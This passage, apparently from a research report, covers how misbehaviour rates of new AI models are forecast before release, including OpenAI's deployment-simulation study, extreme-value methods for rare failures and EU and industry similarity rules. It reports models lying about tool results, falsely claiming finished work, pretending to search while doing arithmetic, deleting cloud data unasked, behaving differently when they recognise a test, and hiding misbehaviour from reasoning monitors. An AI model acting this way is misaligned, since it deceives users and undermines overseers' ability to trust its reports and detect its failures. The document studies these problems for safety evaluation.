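| Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The best method on the random split was among the worst on stronger models. It fits a regression that predicts a model's overall score from its answers to the chosen questions, and the regression fitted on weak models was inaccurate for strong ones. Asking four times as many questions barely helped, because most of the error came from the regression rather than the small sample. The plain average doesn't use other models, so it was equally accurate in both tests.

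Only the corrected average beat the plain average on stronger models. It predicts the new model's answer to every question from earlier models' answers, then uses those predictions to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. For *n* sampled questions out of *N*, the estimate is

sample average + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sample).

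Suppose a model gets 80% on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. The predictor had predicted 84% on those 50 and predicts 78% on the other 950, so the sample was easier than the rest. The 6-point difference applies to 95% of the questions, which lowers the estimate by 5.7 points to 74.3%. A poor predictor will tend to be wrong by similar amounts on both sets of questions, so most of the error cancels. The gain over a plain average was modest, though, averaging 30% on the random split and 13% on stronger models.

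*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeats the stronger-models test with newer methods on seven datasets. Averaging scores on random questions again beat every method except the corrected average, and the results for those two were too close to tell which was better.

The two backtests differ partly because Zhang and colleagues made theirs harder. They withheld the models between the 50th and 70th percentiles from their methods, so every target was well above any model the methods could use. BenchPress could use all models released before its target, often including close competitors. Many of its targets, such as GPT-4.1 nano, were also not the best models of their time. The regressions might have done better with the withheld 20% of models, and BenchPress would probably have done worse without its targets' close competitors.

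The studies agree that a new model's similarity to earlier models matters. Nearly all the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested had larger errors for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend observational scaling laws over BenchPress for predicting a stronger model's scores when the table has no comparably strong model.

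Testing a model directly on 50 questions from a benchmark and averaging the results gave an error of 4.6 points. This is about the same as the reported BenchPress error after running five other benchmarks in full, although the two figures come from different benchmarks and one is a mean while the other is a median. A developer that can run 50 questions from the benchmark it cares about should usually do so. BenchPress is more useful when each task is expensive, as in long tests of AI agents.

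### Forecasting agent scores a year ahead

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the scores of models that did not yet exist. They compared six methods on 38 models, divided into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores.

The most accurate method used the release date to predict general capability, measured by the first principal component of benchmark scores, and then used capability to predict the score on each benchmark. Its typical error for the best models was 8.2 points. Replacing the principal component with Elo ratings, which summarise people's preferences between pairs of answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave an error of 12.5 points. Some of the test periods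 lasted only two months, so the backtest provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

They then forecast scores for January 2026 using the Elo method, which had more data available on leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 54% for agents with a simple set of tools and 87% for agents that developers had carefully optimised. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup.

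The forecast for optimised agents was fairly good. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the forecast. A forecast of no improvement on 62.2% would have been off by 19 points.

The forecast for simple agents was much too low. In September 2025, Anthropic had already reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a command line and a file editor, 23 points above the forecast. The comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues limited their agents to 50 messages. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts did not account for models trained to reason at length before answering. Such models may now do much of the work that used to require an elaborate setup. A trend in scores under one setup can therefore break when the models change, even if the trend for the best agents continues.

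Other forecasts had ranges so wide that any likely outcome would fall within them. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The data behind such forecasts

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public data can support forecasts like these. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Predicting time horizons from training compute requires both figures for the same system, and only seven of the 62 have both. None of the 35 open-weight systems has a measured time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. Companies decide what to disclose, so the gaps are not random, and they are largest for the newest closed models.

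The measurements also come from few sources. One programme, run by the evaluation organisation METR, supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, most of the data will share that bias.

Benchmarks change too. METR revised its time-horizon test, and seven systems have results on both versions. A doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (a slope of about 1.2 on logarithmic scales, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of this difference for faster progress, or for prediction error in a backtest. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between two versions of a test would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested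 on both.

The sample leaves out some AI systems, and developers have private data that could fill some of the gaps. But outsiders checking a developer's forecast have to rely on public data.

### From capability scores to risky behaviour

A good capability forecast is useful for safety because some harms require skill. If a developer can predict that its next model will be much better at hacking, it can prepare stronger safeguards and harder tests before training ends. Such a forecast is much less useful for predicting how often the model will misbehave. General capability has risen steadily and affects nearly every benchmark, which makes scores easy to predict from each other. In the BenchPress table, the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match, although some of these correlations rest on only five models. The lowest of these correlations is 0.62, between a safety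 suite and a coding test. Rates of misbehaviour can also reverse direction between releases, as the attack rates of Anthropic's models did after Mythos 5.

Measuring error in percentage points works for benchmark scores, but it can make a tenfold error in a rare failure rate look small. A backtest for rare behaviour should measure the factor by which each prediction was wrong, and compare it with the error from assuming that the new model fails at the same rate as the previous one.

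Much of BenchPress's accuracy also came from scores already available for the new model, five of which roughly halved the reported error. A developer can always run five more benchmarks before release, but cannot observe real use until afterward.

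## Forecasting misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series before release

Unlike benchmark scores, rates of misbehaviour in real use are mostly private, so testing forecasts of these rates depends on the companies that hold the data. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared three kinds of forecast with the observed rates.

### Three ways to forecast GPT-5.4

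The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 answers, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is also 65.

The test-based forecast uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each behaviour, the researchers fitted

log(rate in use) = α · log(failure rate on the test) + β

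to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test result. A line through three points can go badly wrong. The three earlier models failed 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the test prompts on sexual content, and they produced disallowed sexual content in 69, 53 and 89 of every 100,000 answers in use. The model with the worst test result had the best record in use, so the fitted line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the prompts, for which the line predicts a rate of 54. The actual rate was 110.

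In deployment simulation, the researchers pick a random user message from a real conversation with an earlier model, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated grader labels the answers, and the share it flags as misbehaviour is the forecast. The researchers simulated only one answer per conversation because longer simulations had not noticeably improved the estimates in preliminary trials.

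Carrying a rate forward assumes that the new model behaves like the old one. The test-based forecast assumes that the old relation between test results and real use still holds, so a conditional shift can make it wrong. Simulation measures the new model's behaviour directly and reuses only the conversations from the old one. But it assumes that people will ask the new model much the same things, and that the model behaves in the simulation as it would in the product.

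### Freezing and scoring the forecasts

Eleven of the 20 behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4's deployment, and about 200,000 from each of the other three. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

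Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and froze new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in the test-based forecasts and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate. Correcting each one made the simulation look worse by comparison.

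They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the observed count. If a grader flags *K* of *N* answers, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*,

and lower is better. To compare two methods, they took the difference in score for every behaviour, reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination, and counted how often the average favoured simulation at least as much as the real one did. That share is the p-value.

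| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against the carried-forward rate | Simulation against the test-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrected figures do not support the claim that simulation beats the carried-forward rate. They favour simulation over the test-based forecast, but Williams and colleagues do not treat 0.047 as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

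### Predicting the direction of change

Simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). These cases cover three releases and the nine kinds of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts measures. Across all 20 behaviours, simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

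Simulation was right in every case that the test prompts got right, and in five more. Three of those five concern extremist content, where every model had a test failure rate of 0.0%, so the test could not indicate a direction. The other two concern help with violent crime. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right, and the test prompts got two right. Simulation's advantage looks real, but its size is uncertain.

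For these comparisons the researchers used simulated rates for both the new model and the old one, so a constant bias in the simulation cancels out. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14 to 25 per 100,000 answers, and the real rate rose from 18 to 39. The simulation underestimated both real rates but still predicted the increase.

### Why the previous model's rate is hard to beat

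The table gives forecasts and outcomes for ten of the 20 behaviours, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Carried forward from GPT-5.2 | Test-based forecast | Simulation | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | none | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
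| Extremist content | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | none | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

If the previous model's rate of a behaviour is used as the forecast for the new model, the error equals the factor by which the real rate changed. This forecast is almost perfect when successive models behave alike, and it takes no extra work. Simulation has errors even when the rate stays the same, because the simulated setting differs from the product. Simulation was closer for only three of the nine behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but for eight of the 11 whose rates changed more. For example, the rate of lying about tools roughly tripled, and simulation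 predicted the new rate to within 5%.

Part of that contrast comes from the grouping, because the behaviours that changed are also the ones the carried-forward rate got wrong. A developer cannot group behaviours this way before release and can see only where the two forecasts disagree. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts differed by a factor of 1.5 or more for eight behaviours, and simulation was closer to the outcome for four. A large predicted change was therefore worth investigating, but not yet a reliable estimate.

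The overall result also depends on the scoring rule. For small rates, the expected penalty for forecasting *p* when the true rate is *q* is about *q* log(*q*/*p*) − *q* + *p*. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is therefore 100 times as large at 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000, so common behaviours dominate the average. Fabricated facts, the most common behaviour, counted so heavily against simulation that excluding them would make the average difference favour simulation.

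The two methods perform almost equally on other summary measures. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the carried-forward rate. Any forecast that ranks the behaviours roughly correctly will have a high correlation, because their rates range from 2 to more than 300 per 100,000. Both methods had a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the same median for simulation across all its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

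### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web tool for arithmetic while pretending to search, first appeared in GPT-5.1 and made up most of that model's deceptive behaviour at release. Earlier models provided no rate on which to base a forecast, and no test prompts targeted the behaviour. An OpenAI post from December 2025, quoted in a forum comment by Jayjader, attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

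A simulation could have revealed GPT-5.1's misbehaviour before release. When Williams and colleagues had the model answer old GPT-5 conversations, an automated search of the answers found the behaviour, although nothing like it had occurred in the original conversations. They ran this search after the fact, on one fairly common behaviour, so they call it limited evidence that the search would catch others. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, and a search of the real conversations found none. That result assumes the search catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

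Yet the simulation's largest error was also on calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Carrying GPT-5.2's rate forward gave a forecast that was off by a factor of only 3.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Comparing the rate in this simulation with the real rate isolates the effect of the simulated environment. Comparing it with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The two effects multiply to give the full error, so they can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast matches the real rate despite both errors.

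The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated answers with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

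A developer could also correct for a stable bias by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, much closer to the actual 63 than the simulation's 37. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, the correction reduces the median error from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.25. Nine behaviours in one release are too few to show that the correction generally helps, and it would fail if the environment affected the two models differently.

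The choice of conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues drew them from a long period, which gives broader coverage, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this weekly variation.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

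A forecast from simulated conversations would be misleading if the model could tell that they were simulated. Williams and colleagues used three methods to check whether GPT-5.2 could tell. They asked separate copies of the model to classify whole conversations as real use or tests. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model.

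| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures, and the model classified 5.1% of them as tests. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do. Features such as exam-style questions made traditional tests recognisable.

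Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Developers therefore cannot correct for testing by assuming that results are always too favourable, which is a further reason to measure behaviour in realistic conversations.

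### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations. To test how well they could forecast without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

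Outsiders also lack the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when looking for deception and similar behaviour. Without it, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance. An outsider could therefore make a rough forecast for an ordinary chat model. It is unclear whether this would work as well for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models.

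### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, answered conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment. The simulation predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than from GPT-5.5, about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and no calculator hacking. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so testing 20 behaviours could produce up to two false findings on average even if nothing had changed.

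When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's own deployment to check its simulation environment, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Improving a forecasting method can therefore prevent a fair check of earlier forecasts, unless the developer also keeps running the old version.

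Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with the real one mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. They then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, which raised the rate to 49.5%. A judge that could not tell the sessions apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

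A simulation of this kind predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

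Two other results make the fall harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. These figures may overstate how artificial the simulation was, because several different models produced the original sessions, and OpenAI found almost the same rate of metagaming in simulated and real use. When the tasks where either model showed awareness were left out, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, which the monitor reads, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

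The forecast also applies only to tasks like those in the sample. In the simulated hacking exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra attempted attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which reverses their order on the internal coding tasks. The two results can both be correct, because ordinary engineering work gives a model few opportunities to attack other people's software.

### Graders, independence and step changes

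Every rate in the study depends on automated graders, and the same graders label both the simulated and the real answers. If a grader misses half of all cases, both the forecast and the measured outcome are halved, so the forecast still looks accurate. The study therefore tests whether simulation predicts what the graders will flag, which is narrower than predicting how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI describes its grader for fabricated facts as less precise than others, and the average score went against simulation only because of the results for fabricated facts.

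OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders, and the validation study covers only the Thinking models of one series, in the filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods. Some outside scrutiny is under way. Transluce, an independent research organisation, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations by its staff in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). An independent test of the forecasts would also need another developer to run the method on its own traffic, which Williams and colleagues encourage.

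They also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a step change in what models can do. Old conversations contain the requests people made of old models. If a new model can work alone for days, few past conversations will resemble the tasks people give it, and replaying a million of them will not make up for that. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents. It then built new tests from the failures it had observed, reasoning that useful evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as in kind.

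## Deciding what a prediction can support

Once a developer has a forecast for a new model, they have to decide how much direct testing the forecast can replace. That depends mainly on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones.

### A procedure with three outcomes

Before testing, the developer sets the highest acceptable rate for each behaviour and lists what has changed in training, tools and deployment. They also run the detection checks and backtest the predictor on past releases. They can then judge whether the new model falls inside the population of earlier models, at its edge or outside it.

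| Position | Typical evidence | Use of earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Many earlier models have similar traits, training and tools, and the new model's answers fit its traits | Direct the testing and replace part of it |
| Edge | Few earlier models have similar traits, or a recent change has effects that past releases reveal only roughly | Replace less of the testing, with wider bounds |
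| Outside | No earlier model has comparable traits, tools or tasks, or the predictor failed its backtests | Suggest what to test, but replace nothing |

The developer should repeat this judgement for each behaviour, since a model may be inside the population for harassment but outside it for cyberattacks. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should make the judgement, because an "inside" verdict saves time and money.

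### One model of each kind

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a new model falsely claims to have run a check in less than 0.2% of conversations. The forecast from earlier models is 0.1%. Without that forecast, the developer would need about 1,500 test conversations with no failures.

A developer can use the mixed prior from partial pooling, which combines Beta(1, 999) with Beta(1, 99), to express doubt about how well the forecast applies. The weight on Beta(1, 99) is the developer's probability that the new model is unusual.

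The first model has a capability score of 0.5 on the scale from the nineteen-model example, average refusal strictness and the same tools as its predecessors. It falls within the population of earlier models, and the developer gives the unusual part a weight of 10%. About 560 conversations without a failure are then enough. If some unmeasured change in training made the true failure rate 0.5%, that many conversations would still have a 94% chance of producing at least one failure.

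The developer can use the 940 conversations they saved to test behaviours with high predicted rates, or those where the forecast from deployment simulation differs from the previous model's rate. The 560 conversations must remain a random sample of expected use. Prompts chosen to provoke failures are good for finding problems, but not for estimating the rate in ordinary use.

The second model scores 1.5, between the two most capable calibration models, and its developer has added a new stage of training. The model is at the edge, so the developer raises the weight on the unusual part to 50%.

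The third model scores 2.5 and can work alone for days, which no earlier model could do, so it is outside the population and the developer needs the full 1,500. They also have to be tasks of realistic length, since short conversations would not represent how the model will be used.

| Position | Weight on the unusual part | 95% bound before testing | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
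| Inside | 10% | 0.7% | 560 |
| Edge | 50% | 2.3% | 800 |
| Outside | No prior from earlier models | None | 1,500 |

The weights are judgements, but overconfidence about the first model would only slightly reduce the number of conversations needed. Even with no weight on the unusual part, the developer would need about 500.

A model that performs exactly as forecast has only a 57% chance of completing 560 conversations without a failure, so the developer should plan for some failures. After one failure, they need to test the model on more conversations. After several, they should reconsider whether it belongs to the same population as the earlier models.

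### The cost of doing without earlier models

The calculation that gave 1.5% for 200 clean prompts also gives the number of independent trials, all without a failure, that a developer needs to rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

That is about 3,000 trials for a rate of 0.1% and about 30 million for a rate of one in 10 million. The lower rate matters for popular products, because a service with 100 million conversations a day would still see about ten failures a day. Running 30 million trials would cost $300,000 if each is a test conversation costing one cent, and $300 million if each is an agent task costing $10.

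These numbers of trials are minimums. A single failure raises the number needed to establish a 0.1% limit from 3,000 to about 4,700. To have a 95% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, a model must fail less than about once in 58,000 trials, which is far below the 0.1% limit that the test is meant to establish.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and makes 30 variations of each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. By the effective-sample-size formula used earlier for related models, the 3,000 trials count as only about 770 independent trials, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.4%. An automated grader that misses half of all failures also doubles the number of trials needed to reach a given limit.

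### Extrapolating from small tests of one model

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce the number of queries needed by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. The same query can produce different answers, so it has an elicitation probability, the probability that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that has never caused a failure may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

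The method forecasts how high this probability will be for the worst query in a large deployment:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of *n* queries, find the score that one query in *n* should exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

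The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a Gumbel distribution, so log *S* is nearly linear in the score.

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 2,400.

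Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities, so they could measure values far too small to observe by sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

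The method was also tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more realistic measure, which samples at least 100 answers per query and counts those with useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This measure takes far more compute because every query needs many answers.

A deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of any failure in the whole deployment. With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

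This method does not depend on earlier models, so a developer can use it on a model outside the population. It replaces the assumption that models are alike with two others: that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the line fitted to ten points stays straight far beyond them. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between test and deployment queries, but they note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses because of what it can do, which is most likely with a model unlike its predecessors. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, and their forecasts had no uncertainty estimates. A developer could use such forecasts to decide where to test next, but a forecast failure rate of one in 10 million would be much weaker evidence than 30 million trials without a failure.

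### Rules that give credit for similarity

Several existing rules already let a developer do less because a new model resembles an earlier one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models trail the frontier. A model counts as pre-frontier, and safe to develop and deploy as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below set limits on every listed benchmark of general capability. The example places these behind the frontier of early 2024.
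- It scores below further limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. The template sets these well below both human experts and reference models.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

When any condition fails, the developer has to begin much more thorough evaluations. It must repeat these for any model with at least four times the effective training compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Because the comparison is with the last model evaluated, two successive threefold increases would together trigger a new evaluation. The six-month rule covers improvements made after the main training, which the compute rule could miss. The template leaves the benchmark limits blank, so each company decides how strict they are.

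The EU's code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), compares a new model with a specific earlier one, separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model":

- It reached the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
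- The developer has sufficient knowledge of its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
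- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in its characteristics could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

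The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and justify to the AI Office its comparison of the new model with the reference model. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped.

The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* words the last two conditions differently. It requires the benchmarks to cover both general and risk-specific capabilities, but omits architecture and affordances from the list of differences. Under that wording, a developer who gave an old model powerful new tools might have to treat the tools as "other reasonable grounds".

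The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The company can do most of its safety work on Opus if it shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two. This makes sense for harms that require skill, but it is less convincing for propensities. In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment with harmful histories, Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe choices slightly more often than the larger Opus 4.7.

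The code's explicit exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny. The developer need not bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, six-monthly updates also stop. The code does not explicitly exempt the developer from running its own evaluations. But the third condition covers only what the developer knows or has reason to suspect, and independent evaluators might have found something the developer missed.

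The requirement that a reference model have had a full assessment seems intended to prevent gradual drift. If each similarly safe model could serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of one point would add up to ten points without a full assessment. Models released before July 2025 are exempt from this requirement.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these provisions.

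Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body on its members' practices, describes two ways to argue from an earlier model that a new one is safe. The first is that the new model is broadly less capable than one that was safe without safeguards. The second is that it is about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe, and will have similar safeguards. The second argument depends on the safeguards working as well on the new model as on the earlier one, which capability scores cannot establish.

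### What triggers a fresh assessment

Capability is the most common trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Every policy covered in the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and evaluations to check whether models were approaching them.

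The Frontier Model Forum adds that new kinds of capabilities, such as computer use or extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even if the model scores lower on traditional benchmarks. Experts then judge whether the new capability changes the risk. A new modality that could help with laboratory biology might justify thorough testing, while basic computer use or a longer context might not.

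The EU code has the broadest list of reasons to reassess a model. A developer must update its assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Such grounds include new tools, further training, more computing power when the model runs, a material change in how people use the model, and evidence that the evaluations no longer reflect the model's behaviour outside the test. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

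Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model also count, so earlier models can provide evidence against a new one as well as for it. The code requires a safety margin in every decision about acceptable risk, and lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties to consider. A record of past prediction errors would be a natural basis for that margin.

The table compares how the three approaches respond to different kinds of new model.

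| What is new | Pre-frontier template | EU's similarity rule | Industry report's relative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capability scores | Ends pre-frontier status at a set limit | Disqualifies the model unless the gain is minor and harmless | Leads to deeper assessment near a threshold |
| New tools or modalities | No trigger unless a listed score rises | Disqualifies the model if the developer foresees materially higher risk | Experts decide whether to assess separately |
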